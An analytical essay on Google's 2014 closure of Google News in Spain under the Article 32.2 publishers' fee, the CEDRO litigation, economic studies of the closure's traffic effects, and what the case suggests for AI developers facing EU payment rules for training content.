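# Leaving a market instead of paying for content: Google News in Spain and what it predicts for AI developers in the EU

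## How a company can respond to a law that makes it pay for content

In December 2014, Google closed Google News in Spain, two weeks before a law took effect that required such services to pay publishers for the extracts they showed, even publishers who would have provided them for free. Google also removed Spanish newspapers from the more than 70 other editions of Google News, as Clendenning and Liedtke reported in *Spanish news to vanish from Google News globally* (2014). Google reopened the service in June 2022, citing a new copyright law that let Spanish publishers decide for themselves how to earn money from their content.

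The European Union now regulates companies that build AI models, and its politicians are discussing further rules, including payment for the articles, books and pictures used to train the models. The closure of Google News in Spain shows that a company will sometimes give up a product rather than pay for the content it uses. Whether an AI developer would do the same in Europe depends on what the law demands, what the product earns, and what else the company could do.

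### Aggregators, snippets and the rights in a news article

A news aggregator collects headlines and short extracts from many news sites and links to the full articles. The extracts, called snippets, are often only a sentence or two long. Google News is the best-known aggregator, but Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, also counted feed readers such as My Yahoo! and phone apps such as Flipboard as aggregators in its *Propuesta referente a la modificación del artículo 32.2 del Proyecto de Ley* (2014).

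Publishers complain that aggregators build a business on other people's reporting, and aggregators reply that they send publishers readers. Both can be right about different newspapers. A newspaper that gains more from the visits than it loses has good reason to let an aggregator use its snippets for free, and the CNMC thought many publishers did gain overall. Any site owner can block an aggregator's crawler for free by editing a file called robots.txt, and the CNMC took a publisher's failure to do so as a sign that it wanted the traffic. That inference is a little hasty, because a newspaper may dislike aggregation and still fear being the only one missing from the aggregator's page.

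Both copyright and a related right can cover the snippet. Copyright starts with the creator of a work, here the reporter who wrote the article. A related right protects someone else who helped bring a work to the public. WIPO's *What is Intellectual Property?*, a booklet from the United Nations agency for the subject, lists performers, record producers and broadcasters, and describes their rights as similar to copyright but sometimes more limited and shorter. Article 15 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) also gives newspaper and magazine publishers a related right, known as the press publishers' right, over the online use of their publications by commercial services. The right does not cover hyperlinks, bare facts, or "individual words or very short extracts". The directive sets no word limit, so publishers and services can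 dispute in court whether a given snippet is short enough to be exempt.

### Three kinds of payment rule

The press publishers' right lets the parties set the price, which can be zero. The directive's preamble states that nothing in the directive prevents rightholders from licensing their works for free. Germany had passed a national law of this type in 2013, and most German news groups then let Google keep using their content without payment (Letai, 2014, *Thus bad begins and worse remains behind*).

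Under unwaivable compensation, by contrast, the publisher cannot give up the payment the law grants it, so no contract can reduce the price to zero. In the Spanish bill that the CNMC examined, an aggregator could show short fragments without the publisher's permission, but it owed "equitable compensation" for them through a collecting society, an organisation that licenses works and collects payments for many rightholders.

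One argument for barring publishers from waiving the fee is that, if each can waive it, each fears that its rivals will, and all may end up waiving it even though all would prefer to be paid. The CNMC knew, however, that some publishers considered aggregation clearly good for them and that others licensed their content for free distribution, and it concluded that publishers should always be able to waive compensation.

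A company owes a levy on revenue whether or not it uses the content. Australia passed such a levy in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (2026), a platform with a significant search or social media service and more than A$250 million in local advertising revenue owes 2.5% of that revenue, even if it carries no news. It can reduce the levy by signing deals with at least eight news businesses. Each dollar paid to a large publisher reduces the levy by A$1.50, and each dollar paid to a small or medium-sized one reduces it by A$2. No single deal can cancel more than a quarter of the total levy.

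Under the Australian levy, a platform with A$1 billion in local advertising would owe A$25 million if it signed no deals with publishers. It could clear that bill with about A$16.7 million in deals with only large publishers, or A$12.5 million with only smaller ones. The levy is designed to make paying publishers the cheaper option. When the Australian Government announced the plan in *Albanese Government to establish News Bargaining Incentive*, it said it did not intend to raise revenue. The levy does not cover AI companies, though some proposals in Europe would impose a broadly similar charge on them.

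### What the company can do

A company that faces any of these rules has six broad responses. In rough order of what they cost its users, it can:

1. pay, and carry on as before;
2. negotiate an exemption, or a settlement that takes the place of the duty, as Google did in France in 2013 with a €60 million fund for the press;
3. change the product so that the duty shrinks or no longer applies, for instance by showing headlines without snippets;
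4. drop the content that triggers the duty and keep the rest of the product;
5. drop the product and keep selling others in the country;
6. leave the market altogether.

The order is not strict, because a company that pays may pass the cost on in its prices, and some users would rather lose a feature than pay more for it. Much also depends on how the legislator defined the duty to pay. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Consultation on the News Bargaining Incentive now open* (2026) criticises the country's earlier code for letting platforms escape their obligations by removing news, which is the fourth response. Under the levy, a platform without news owes the same 2.5%, so removing news does not avoid payment.

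"Withdrawal" here means that a company stops offering a product, or part of one, in a jurisdiction because of a law there. The withdrawal is partial if the company stays in the market and removes only one feature, product or kind of content. Google's withdrawal in Spain was partial. It closed Google News there and removed Spanish content from Google News elsewhere, but its search engine kept operating in Spain and listing Spanish newspapers. People who cite the case as proof that technology companies leave countries tend to omit that Google's search engine stayed.

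AI developers can also move their copying abroad. An aggregator cannot do this without losing its readers, because it uses the content when it shows them snippets in their own country. To train a language model, a developer copies an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. The developer can then run the finished model anywhere. Because copyright is largely national, a developer that dislikes one country's rules on copying can train its model in another and still sell it in the first.

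How much a developer gains by moving its training out of the EU depends on the rule it would escape. Article 4 of the European Union's directive, the text and data mining exception, lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out by reserving the right, for example in machine-readable form on a website. A developer training inside the EU would need a licence for works whose owners have opted out, while one training elsewhere would be subject to the law of that place. Legislators can remove any gain from moving with a market-access trigger, a rule that imposes the duty on any company selling in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Moving also doesn't help with retrieval, where a chatbot fetches web pages when a user asks a question and bases its answer on them, because in that respect the chatbot is much closer to an aggregator.

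### When leaving is the better choice

It helps to have a rough way of comparing these cases. The condition below is a home-made device for that purpose, with no standing in law or economics, and it needs four quantities, all measured over the same period:

- B is what the service earns in the jurisdiction, directly and through the company's other products, after running costs but before the new duty.
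- C is what the duty costs there if the company stays.
- P is the precedent cost, meaning what the company expects to lose elsewhere if its compliance encourages other countries to pass the same law.
- L is the liability that remains after leaving.

Staying and paying is worth B − C − P. Leaving is worth −L. So leaving beats staying when

C + P > B + L

and the company will choose it only if no adapted version of the product does better than both.

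B is easy to underestimate. Google defended the Spanish closure by saying that Google News showed no advertising and made no money. Six years earlier, Google vice president Marissa Mayer had estimated that the service was worth about $100 million, because its readers went on to make searches that did carry advertising. *What's Google News worth?* (Fortt, 2008) compared the service to the cheap buffet in a casino. The figure is an executive's estimate from a conference lunch and covers far more than Spain, but it shows that a service without advertising can still have a B above zero.

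P is the hardest to estimate. It is the sum, over all other countries, of the cost of the same duty there multiplied by how much more likely that country is to pass the law if the company pays than if it leaves. P can be much larger than C when a small country acts first and many others are waiting to see how the company responds.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company runs a small news service without advertising, which is worth €2 million a year to it in one country because it brings visits to its other products. A new fee there would cost €1.5 million. The company offers the same service in twenty other countries of similar size and thinks that paying would raise the chance of a copycat law in each by 20 percentage points, so P is 20 × 0.2 × €1.5 million, or €6 million. It would owe nothing after closing the service. C + P is €7.5 million and B + L is €2 million,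 so the company leaves. Without the precedent cost it would have stayed, since €1.5 million is less than €2 million.

Suppose instead that a company sells a large AI assistant service to subscribers across a continent and earns €900 million a year there. The duty costs €60 million, of which €20 million settles claims over past copying that the company would owe even if it left. The precedent cost is €200 million. C + P is therefore €260 million and B + L is €920 million, so leaving would cost €660 million more than staying. With the other figures fixed, the duty would have to rise from €60 million to more than €720 million to meet the condition for leaving.

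| € million a year | Small free service | Large paid service |
|---|---|---|
| B, earnings | 2 | 900 |
| C, cost of the duty | 1.5 | 60 |
| P, precedent cost | 6 | 200 |
| L, liability after leaving | 0 | 20 |
| Value of staying and paying | −5.5 | 640 |
| Value of leaving | 0 | −20 |

Adapting the product can change the answer for both services. If the law exempts bare headlines, the small service might drop its snippets, lose half its value and owe nothing. That leaves €1 million a year, which is better than closing. If the law also charges for headlines, dropping snippets does not avoid the payment and the service closes. The large service might remove only the feature that gives rise to the duty to pay, so its customers would keep the rest of the assistant. Suppose this leaves only the €20 million for past copying to pay, and sets no precedent. Removing the feature is then better for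 the company than paying for it, as long as the removal loses it less than €240 million in earnings.

The condition also shows how a levy like Australia's affects a platform's decision whether to drop news. The platform owes the same charge with or without news, so L equals C, the two cancel, and the condition reduces to P > B. The levy also removes most of P, because a platform that drops news and pays the levy sets the precedent anyway. Dropping news then makes sense only if news was worth almost nothing to the platform.

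The size of the market covered by the law also affects whether a company leaves. When one country acts alone, its neighbours' fees count towards P. When the EU acts as a whole, those fees count towards C instead, but the neighbours' earnings are added to B, and for a profitable product the earnings are larger than the fees. When the press publishers' right was new, a commentary on LexBlog asked whether services would abandon the European market as Google News had abandoned Spain, or whether Günther Oettinger, the former European commissioner behind the first proposal, was right that Europe as a whole was too important to leave.

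### Threats and exits

A company can easily threaten to leave a market. If legislators pass the law anyway, the company must decide again, and it will leave only if leaving is then its best option. The threat is therefore credible when the condition holds and no adapted product does better. Otherwise, leaving would make the company worse off. Australia's assistant treasurer, Daniel Mulino, reasoned in roughly this way about the 2026 levy. The Next Web describes him as relaxed about talk of departure because Australia is a very profitable market for the platforms. In the terms above, he was assuming that B is large.

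Legislators cannot see B. The company knows what its service earns through other products, and it has good reason to understate that figure while a bill is before parliament. It may also know better than anyone how many other governments are waiting to copy the law. A company can sincerely intend to leave a market even when leaving would lose it money there, if its departure would deter legislators elsewhere. This still fits the condition, because P already includes the gain abroad.

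A list of threats is therefore poor evidence about exits. Suppose one company threatens to leave, the government softens the bill, and the company stays. Another company makes the same threat, the government passes the bill unchanged, and that company stays too. Both count as threats without exits, but the first company may have been willing to leave, while the second was bluffing. If few departures follow threats, that could mean threats are empty, or that they work so well that companies rarely need to carry them out.

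A company's response to a law is harder to fake once the law is in force or certain to be. Google announced on 11 December 2014 that it would close Google News in Spain, and it began removing Spanish publishers five days later. Parliament had already approved the law, so there was little left to bargain over.

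## Spain's 2014 fee and the closure of Google News

Law 21/2014, of 4 November 2014, rewrote Article 32.2 of Spain's intellectual property law and created the fee that Google refused to pay. Spaniards called it the "Google tax", or the AEDE fee after the newspaper association that had asked for it. The money went to publishers and not to the state, so it was not really a tax, and it applied to every aggregator, including ones far smaller than Google.

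### What Article 32.2 required

The article was in force from 1 January 2015 to 3 November 2021. CNMC's *Google Derechos Conexos* (2025), a decision in a later competition case, reprints it in full. The article kept the bill's scheme, in which aggregators needed no permission but had to make a payment, through a collecting society, that could not be waived. The payment was due to the publisher or other rights holder. The article covered "non-significant fragments" of content shown by a provider of "electronic content aggregation". The fragments could come from a periodical or from any regularly updated website that aimed to inform, shape public opinion or entertain, so on its face the article covered blogs as well as newspapers.

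Parliament left open both the price and the meaning of "non-significant fragment". In 2021, a Madrid commercial court interpreted the phrase as a passage that is short compared with the article but long enough to give a rough idea of its content (Juzgado de lo Mercantil nº 16 de Madrid, *Sentencia 208/2021*, 2021). A few loose words fell below that threshold and required no payment, while whole paragraphs exceeded it and needed the publisher's permission. Aggregators had no such guidance in 2014. Lorenzetti (2014), in *Google News shutters in Spain in response to ‘Google Tax’ law*, reported a fine of €600,000 for failing to comply.

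CEDRO, the Spanish Reproduction Rights Centre, was the only collecting society authorised for the text of periodicals. The Madrid court applied the ban on waivers strictly and gave no weight to the statements Google had filed from newspaper editors and publishers' associations who opposed the fee.

Search engines had an exemption, though it was narrower than press reports at the time suggested. A service that let people search for isolated words owed no fee if it met three conditions: it had no commercial purpose of its own in showing the extracts, it showed only what it needed to answer a query the user had already made, and it linked to the source page. Google's search engine clearly links to its sources, but it is much more doubtful that it lacks a commercial purpose, since Google sells advertising beside its results. CEDRO's later lawsuit against Google nevertheless did not cover ordinary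 search results.

Photographs always needed permission, which a newspaper could refuse or grant for free. Oddly, the newspaper could not let Google show the extract underneath a photograph for free.

### The case for the fee

AEDE, the association of Spanish newspaper publishers, included El País, El Mundo and ABC. Their circulation had been falling for several years, and online advertising paid much less than print advertising had. Global Voices (2014) described the fee as the newspapers' attempt to make up for the lost readers. According to Letai, AEDE called the draft "the most important step" any Spanish government had taken to protect the press.

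The fee entered the bill late. The early draft that the government sent to the European Commission in May 2013 apparently did not include it, and it appeared in the version that went to parliament in February 2014. The CNMC complained that it had reported on the reform before the clause existed and that, as far as it knew, no other advisory body had seen it. The lower house passed the law that October with the votes of the governing Popular Party.

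The Madrid judgment states the publishers' argument best, although the publishers' side lost the case. The judge accepted that nobody owns the news, but said that a reporter's account of it is creative work and that copyright protects each part of that account as well as the whole. He compared an aggregator to a website that collects single lines from protected poems. He reasoned that the aggregator pays no reporters but gains visits, data and advertising from what other companies have paid reporters to write, while some readers learn enough from the extract and never open the article. Google's experts had replied that aggregation brings newspapers more readers. The judge answered that the same defence would excuse almost any unpaid use of a work, since free distribution always makes an author better known. He added that the aggregator would not use the fragments if they had no value.

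He was also unpersuaded by the argument that unhappy publishers could block the crawler. In his view, the duty to pay arose from the aggregator's decision to use the text, and an aggregator cannot oblige authors to take steps to keep it out. He noted in passing that a newspaper that blocked the crawler might also drop out of search results.

Spanish publishers wanted an unwaivable fee because most publishers in Germany had waived payment. EFF (2014), the American digital rights group, called the German law a "manifest failure", because publishers gave up the payment as soon as they saw how much traffic they stood to lose. They may have valued the traffic more than the fee, but it is equally possible that each gave in for fear that its rivals would. The choices of individual publishers cannot show which is right. Google was about to remove every Spanish newspaper from Google News at once,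 which would help distinguish the two explanations.

### The case against it

Spanish publishers disagreed about the law. AEEPP, an association that had more members than AEDE, most of them smaller publishers, opposed it. Arsenio Escolar, the editor of the newspaper 20 Minutos, wrote that it pleased only the most powerful members of AEDE, and he wondered how long some of them would take to ask Google to reopen its news service. AEEPP later commissioned NERA Economic Consulting's *Impacto sobre la competencia del canon*, a study of the fee's effect on competition. Publishers who released their work under free licences had a particular reason to object, because the fee overrode the licence terms they had already chosen and published.

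The CNMC had other objections besides the ban on waivers. It found no market failure that called for a compulsory payment, and it doubted that anyone could determine in advance which side should pay the other, given how much some publishers were already spending to rank higher in search engines. It also expected the fee to protect the biggest aggregators, which had grown without paying it, while a new rival would owe it from its first day. The legislator could have charged only large companies, but the CNMC thought that would be hard to defend as non-discriminatory. It also saw no reason to let only collecting societies manage the fee when publishers' associations could compete to do so.

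The CNMC's argument is weakest on bargaining power. The agency trusted freely negotiated contracts to settle the matter, but a publisher negotiating alone with Google has rather little leverage. The CNMC's argument about new entrants doesn't depend on bargaining power, and I think it is harder for the fee's defenders to answer.

EFF argued instead that international copyright law protects the right to quote without paying, and that the fee was part of a wider retreat from the right to link. Google later made a version of the quotation argument in the Madrid court, relying on the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The judge rejected it, holding that the convention sets a minimum level of protection, which Spain could exceed, and that its nineteenth-century drafters could not have meant to settle the rules for online aggregators.

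### December 2014

Richard Gingras, the head of Google News, announced the closure in a blog post. European Sources Online's *Google News to start excluding all Spanish media from service* (2014) dates the post to 10 December, and the press carried the news on 11 December. Gingras objected that publishers would have to charge for even the smallest snippet, even if they did not want to. He wrote that this was "simply not sustainable" because Google News carried no advertising and made no money. Letai reported that Google considered the decision final regardless of the fee's amount.

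Google shut down the Spanish edition of Google News on 16 December, the first edition it had closed since the service began in 2002.

When Google removed Spanish publishers from its foreign editions, it hurt the larger newspapers in a market they were trying to build. Readers in Latin America no longer saw news from Spain on Google News, and El País's reports in English disappeared as well. Google may have had a legal reason, since CEDRO might have claimed a fee if a reader in Madrid opened the Mexican edition and it still showed El País. The removal also made the law more expensive for the publishers who had campaigned for it, which Google had no reason to avoid.

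Google kept web search running in Spain as before and did not withdraw its advertising business. By Google's own figures, its services together sent news sites about 10 billion clicks a month worldwide, as Clendenning and Liedtke reported, and Google News accounted for about a tenth of them. If Spain was typical, most of the readers Google sent to Spanish news sites came through web search.

AEDE then asked the Spanish, European and competition authorities to intervene, calling Google "the true gateway to the Internet" in a statement that Global Voices quoted. Twitter users mocked the request, and one asked whether AEDE meant to send tanks to stop a foreign company from closing. There was a serious argument for intervening, since a dominant company can sometimes break competition law by refusing to deal. But Article 32.2 only obliged aggregators to pay for the extracts they showed, not to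 show any.

José Ignacio Wert, the minister responsible for the law, said that Google had been too hasty because it could have negotiated the amount of the fee. Google could have negotiated, but the law did not allow a fee of zero, which was the only amount that Google and many of the publishers would have agreed on.

### Who stayed, and who paid

Some small Spanish aggregators also closed. Menéame, a Spanish site where users post links to news and vote on them, stayed open and boycotted AEDE's newspapers in protest. Its founder, Ricardo Galli, called Google's closure the "thermonuclear option". The boycott could not remove the duty to pay, since an aggregator owed the fee for all publishers' snippets, including those of publishers who had opposed the law. Yahoo declined to tell reporters what it would do with Yahoo News in Spain. It had more to lose than Google by closing because, as EFF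 pointed out, it sold advertising on its news pages.

Nobody paid the fee for more than two years. In January 2017 the left-wing parliamentary group Unidos Podemos introduced a bill to abolish it (Congreso de los Diputados, *Proposición de Ley de derogación del artículo 32.2 del Texto Refundido*, 2017). That June, Upday, a news app that had launched in Spain a few months earlier, reached the first agreement to pay. CEDRO's *Upday agregación de contenidos* (2017) quotes the society's director, Jorge Corrales, calling Upday the first news aggregator in Spain to do so. Upday was not a typical aggregator, because it belonged to the German publishing group Axel Springer, which had its own newspapers and therefore good reason to want such fees to succeed. Another app, Squid, paid later.

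Del Castillo (2025) called the money collected insignificant in a Spanish journalism review. The Madrid court explained that CEDRO could not collect as much as expected because Google had closed Google News.

CEDRO did try to collect from Google. In December 2016 Google had introduced Discover, a mobile feed of news and other articles chosen to suit each user's interests. Each item carried a headline and a photograph, and often a line or two of text. CEDRO considered this to be aggregation and wrote to Google in December 2019. Google refused to pay, and CEDRO sued in November 2020 for at least €1.1 million. The debt could be as high as €14 million, according to the European Publishers Council's *EPC welcomes CEDRO's lawsuit against Google on the non-payment of royalties* (2020), but only Google had the traffic data needed to calculate it. CEDRO also cited its contracts with smaller aggregators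 to support its claim, according to PDLN's *Spain Fights Back*.

CEDRO charged €0.00029203 for each article that a user clicked. It used clicks as a proxy for the visits that newspapers lost, which it could not observe. It assumed that for every reader who clicked, some others had read only the extract, and that the newspaper had lost the advertising income from their visits. The fee had the seemingly perverse effect that an aggregator owed more when it sent newspapers more readers.

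The court dismissed the claim in December 2021, a few weeks after a reform had replaced the fee. It upheld the old provision against all of Google's challenges to its validity, but held that the provision didn't cover Discover. CEDRO's main evidence was a notary's record of one mobile phone, with 26 screenshots. The judge could match only a few of these to their source newspaper pages. In the examples he measured, the text under the headline was 67 to 75 characters long, excluding spaces, which he classed as loose words and not as a fragment. He also called the tariff arbitrary. It depended on two surveys that CEDRO had not produced in court, and CEDRO had estimated some of the clicks by extrapolating from Upday and Squid.

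Wolters Kluwer's *CEDRO vs. GOOGLE DISCOVER*, a commentary on the judgment, found the result surprising because Discover's personalised selection of news is a distinct service from search, and because the supposed loose words often included the whole headline. The criticism seems fair to me, and CEDRO might well have won with better evidence of how Discover worked. CEDRO appealed in January 2022.

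### Why Google closed the service

Under the exit condition from the previous section, leaving is better than staying when C + P > B + L. For Spain, the easiest term to determine is L, the liability that remains after leaving. It was zero, because the fee applied only from 1 January 2015 and Google had closed Google News in Spain two weeks earlier.

CEDRO's tariff, about €292 per million clicks, gives some idea of C, the cost of the duty. Google News was sending news sites about a billion clicks a month worldwide, so if every country had charged CEDRO's rate, the bill would have been about €3.5 million a year, and Spain's share would have been a small part of that. In 2008 Marissa Mayer estimated that the whole service was worth about $100 million. The two figures are years apart and neither is precise, but on these numbers Google could have paid the fee in every country and kept more than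 nine-tenths of the service's value.

So the closure is hard to explain by the Spanish fee, even if the same fee had spread to every other edition of Google News. One reason may be that nobody knew the price in December 2014. CEDRO, or a similar society abroad, might have asked for many times the later rate. The larger risk was probably that Google would have to pay for search too. At CEDRO's rate, all the clicks that Google sent to news sites would have cost about €35 million a year, and if Google had agreed to pay for snippets in Google News, it would have struggled to explain why it owed nothing for the same snippets in search. This risk was not remote. EFF noted with alarm that Günther Oettinger, the new European commissioner for digital policy, was already hinting at similar rules for the whole EU.

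This makes P, the precedent cost, the most likely reason for the closure, but the evidence is indirect. Google refused to pay any amount, as one would expect if it was protecting its position in other countries. One would also expect this if Gingras was right that B, the service's earnings, was close to zero.

If Spanish publishers could have granted a free licence, Google would not have needed to make the calculation. It could have asked for their consent, as it had in Germany, and probably kept most of them in Google News. ECIJA (2022), a Spanish law firm, blames the exit on compulsory collective management because it prevented aggregators from negotiating with publishers individually.

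Google might also have kept a version of Google News that showed little more than headlines. Discover later came close to that, and the Madrid court allowed it. In 2014, though, no court had ruled on how short an extract had to be to avoid the fee, and Gingras believed no snippet was short enough. Two years after closing Google News in Spain, Google was again showing Spanish readers a feed of newspaper headlines in its search app.

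## What the closure did to Spanish news sites

Google removed every Spanish newspaper from Google News at once, so no newspaper could win readers from a rival by staying listed. This gave economists a rare chance to measure whether an aggregator helps or harms the sites it links to.

A news aggregator can both increase and reduce visits to news sites. Through market expansion, it brings a site readers who had never heard of it or would not have gone looking for it. Through substitution, readers get what they want from the headline and snippet and do not click. In a milder form of substitution, readers click through to an article but skip the newspaper's home page, where advertising earns more. Both effects probably operate at most newspapers, and the dispute is about which is larger. When an aggregator closes, visits to news sites should fall if expansion is the larger effect and rise if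 substitution is.

### Following the readers

Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, used the browsing records of more than 100,000 people in Spain who used Microsoft products on desktop computers and had agreed to let researchers use their data. They wanted to compare people who had used Google News before it closed with people who had not. People who seek out a news aggregator probably like news more than other people do, so the economists needed to match each Google News user with a non-user who had similar tastes.

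The paper calls these partners a "synthetic control group". The term usually means a weighted blend of several untreated cases, but here each Google News user had a single partner. The economists chose the partners as follows:

1. They divided the data into the weeks before the closure on 16 December 2014, an adjustment period of three weeks, and a matching period that began on 7 January 2015.
2. They ranked all users by their behaviour in the matching period, on six measures: all pages viewed, news pages, news articles, news pages reached through search, breaking news, and hard news, which meant anything except sport and celebrities.
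3. They compared each Google News user's ranks with those of every non-user and combined the differences into one score. A low score meant a close match.
4. They took the Google News users in random order and gave each one the closest partner still free.
5. They compared the partners' reading before the closure, when only one of each pair had used Google News.

The economists matched people by what they read after Google News closed. Everyone then had the same ways of finding news, so two people who read alike probably had similar tastes. If only one of them had used Google News, their reading before the closure would have differed, and the economists wanted to measure that difference. They matched 2,317 pairs of fairly regular news readers.

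The method could still give a wrong estimate if Google News had permanently changed its users' habits, or if some partners had read unusually heavily in January. Heavy January reading would make those partners look like close matches and then exaggerate the gap in the autumn. There is fairly good evidence against both possibilities. The two groups read almost identical amounts during the three adjustment weeks, which the economists had not used for matching. The partners' reading was also stable before and after the closure, apart from the holidays and a spike when Princess Cristina was indicted on corruption charges.

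Before the closure, the Google News users had viewed 19.7% more news pages than their partners, including the Google News home page, and 9.6% more pages on publishers' own sites. Athey and colleagues treat these gaps as the amount of reading lost to the closure. The percentages are differences between logarithms, so they slightly overstate the falls, which come to about 18% and 9%.

The next table breaks down the gap on publishers' sites. A positive figure means that Google News users had viewed more pages than their partners, so the closure reduced publishers' page views.

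| Pages viewed | All publishers | 20 largest | Smaller publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All news pages | 9.6% | 2.2% (not significant) | 26.3% |
| Articles | 28.8% | 20.1% | 44.6% |
| Home pages | −8.5% | −13.7% | 4.6% (not significant) |

Smaller publishers lost much of this readership. The 20 largest lost article views but gained home page views, and the two roughly cancelled out. Home pages earn more from advertising, so a large newspaper could have lost article readers and still made more money, but the economists had no revenue data to check this. The estimated change in large publishers' total views was close to zero, but its margin of error runs from a small gain to a loss of about 7%.

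Readers who came through Google News spent time reading the articles they opened. The gap on publishers' sites was 17% when measured by time instead of pages, and even the 20 largest publishers lost about 10%. But advertisers mostly paid by the page view, so the extra time may have earned publishers little.

Google News users also spread their reading over more outlets. Athey and colleagues measured this with an index that equals 1 when someone reads about a topic at only one outlet. For articles on Catalan independence, the index averaged 0.80 when readers went directly to news sites and 0.53 when they came through Google News.

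Some kinds of news were much harder to replace than others. The economists sorted articles into about 300 topics by comparing them with Spanish Wikipedia, then estimated how much each of five characteristics added to the fall in reading. Thin coverage in a reader's usual newspapers added the most, about 30%. Breaking news added 22%, hard news 14%, and the popularity of a topic only 6%. Thin coverage across the whole Spanish press made no measurable difference. Readers therefore typically lost stories that other newspapers had covered but their own had not. Reading of breaking news on topics that a reader's usual newspapers covered thinly fell by almost 70%.

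The sample left out phones and covered less than half of news browsing on computers. Microsoft Research supported the work, and Microsoft's own aggregator, Bing News, also closed in Spain.

### Following the sites

Calzada and Gil (2020), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, measured visits to whole sites instead of the behaviour of individual readers. They used estimates of desktop visits between June 2014 and May 2015 from SimilarWeb, a web measurement company. Visits to news sites rise and fall for many reasons, so they used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change at 50 Spanish outlets with the change at outlets in France and Italy, where Google News stayed open.

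An example with invented numbers shows why the comparison matters. Suppose these are the average daily visits to a group of sites in each country:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish sites | 100,000 | 104,000 | +4% |
| Italian sites | 200,000 | 230,000 | +15% |

Visits to the Spanish sites rose after the closure, but more slowly than visits to the Italian ones. If Spanish visits would have grown as fast as Italian visits without the closure, they would have reached 115,000 a day. On that assumption, the closure reduced Spanish visits by 11,000 a day, or 9.6%.

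Calzada and Gil did this for every site and every day at once, with an equation that in simplified form is

ln(visits) = β × (Spain × after) + site effect + day effect + error

The term in brackets is 1 for a Spanish site after the closure and 0 otherwise. The site effect accounts for some sites always being bigger than others, and the day effect accounts for events that change traffic in all the countries at once. β is the change specific to Spain after the closure. The full model also let the countries follow different trends from year to year.

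They found that daily visits to Spanish outlets fell by 8% to 14%, and that the loss grew over the first six weeks. Outlets with fewer visits or a smaller share of foreign readers lost more. Their VoxEU summary, *News aggregators and the reform of the copyright legislation in Europe*, reports that sports and regional outlets lost the most, national outlets lost little, and business outlets had no measurable loss. Advertising revenue also fell, but less on front pages than on inside pages, which is consistent with Athey and colleagues' finding that large publishers' home pages gained readers.

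These findings assume that Spanish traffic would otherwise have moved like French and Italian traffic. That assumption is less reliable for January 2015, when the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo sent huge numbers of French readers to news sites. In a 2016 draft that relied mainly on France, Calzada and Gil estimated a fall of 20%, which shrank to 11% once they allowed for a separate French trend. The published version improved the comparison by adding Italy. The draft's largest figure, a 26% fall at Catalan-language sites, needs particular caution because it came from a handful of outlets, whose readership might have dropped anyway after Catalonia's unofficial independence vote in November 2014.

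It is also hard to see how closing Google News could have reduced visits to the sites so much. Search Engine Journal looked at SimilarWeb's figures for Spanish news and media sites from January to November 2014. About 30% of their desktop visits came from search, and almost 3% of those came from news search, so news search accounted for less than 1% of desktop visits. Yet in the 2016 draft, visits from search fell by 12%, direct visits by 14%, visits from social networks by 13% and visits from other links by 10%.

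Calzada and Gil suggest that Google News made people aware of newspapers they later visited directly, and that its readers shared stories with friends. Both are plausible, and the first would explain why the loss grew over several weeks. But visits from every source would also have fallen by similar amounts if Spanish interest in the news had dropped relative to French interest. The published range of 8% to 14% may therefore include some decline unrelated to Google.

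### The German comparison

Calzada and Gil also studied two weeks in Germany, from 23 October to 5 November 2014, when Google showed only shortened entries for publishers that had refused to let it use longer extracts for free. They found no significant change in visits across all the outlets that refused, but visits to those controlled by Axel Springer, a large publishing group, fell by 8%.

This result helps explain why most German publishers waived payment. Axel Springer lost visits while its rivals still had full entries in Google News. In Spain, where every newspaper disappeared together, Athey and colleagues found no clear loss of page views at the 20 largest publishers. Large publishers may therefore have had more to fear from rivals keeping full entries in Google News than from its closure. If so, the argument for barring waivers has some merit. Smaller Spanish publishers lost readers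 even though their rivals had disappeared too, so the traffic itself was valuable to them.

The comparison is imperfect because the estimate of Axel Springer's loss is based on ten outlets over two weeks, and because even the more popular half of Spanish outlets lost 8% of their visits in the 2016 draft's estimates.

### Publishers on both sides

The first detailed estimate came from *Impacto del Nuevo Artículo 32.2 de la Ley de Propiedad Intelectual* (Posada de la Concha, Gutiérrez García and Hernández Cobos, 2015), the study that AEEPP, the association of mostly smaller publishers, had commissioned from NERA. Using audience figures from the measurement firm comScore for the first three months of 2015, it found that traffic had fallen by more than 6% on average and by 14% at small publications. It put the loss to publishers at about €10 million a year and the loss to readers at €1.85 billion.

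AEEPP had campaigned against the fee and wanted evidence for its case. The traffic figures could still be right, and they are lower than Calzada and Gil's. The client's interest matters more where the consultants had to choose their own assumptions, as they did for the €1.85 billion estimate, which puts a money value on the extra time readers would spend looking for news without aggregators. That estimate is 185 times the loss to publishers and many times what Marissa Mayer had thought Google News was worth to Google worldwide, so it is best treated as an illustration. Posada de la Concha and colleagues themselves thought it a little early to judge the law's full effect.

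They also listed smaller services that had closed or cut back because of the law, including a food industry news site that had run for almost fourteen years and a Bee Gees fan site. Spanish news sites lost the links from these services too, so the closure of Google News may not have caused all of the measured fall.

News Media Alliance, a trade group of publishers that favoured such laws, reviewed selected Spanish sites in *Google News Shutdown Not Such a Bad Thing in Spain*. It called the loss of traffic "low and temporary" and found that many sites had gained monthly visitors since 2014. As the invented example above shows, a rising total proves little, since the sites might have grown faster with Google News open. The group's argument that publishers gain when readers come to them directly is stronger, and the home-page figures from Athey and colleagues support it for the largest newspapers.

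### Why the figures differ

Athey and colleagues found that page views fell by close to 10% among people who had used Google News, while Calzada and Gil found that visits from all readers fell by close to 10%. Athey and colleagues consider the two results almost identical in size, but the results describe different groups. If Google News users accounted for a fifth of all news reading in Spain, a 10% fall among them would reduce the total by only 2%. Both studies found that closing the aggregator reduced traffic and that small outlets suffered most, but neither confirms the other's estimate of how much traffic fell.

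Athey and colleagues compared people within Spain, so a Spanish scandal or a French attack affected both groups alike. Their design is therefore more convincing on cause, but less informative about a site's total loss. Calzada and Gil measured the total loss, but had to rely on other countries to estimate what would have happened in Spain without the closure. NERA's figures stop after three months, while Calzada and Gil followed the sites for more than five.

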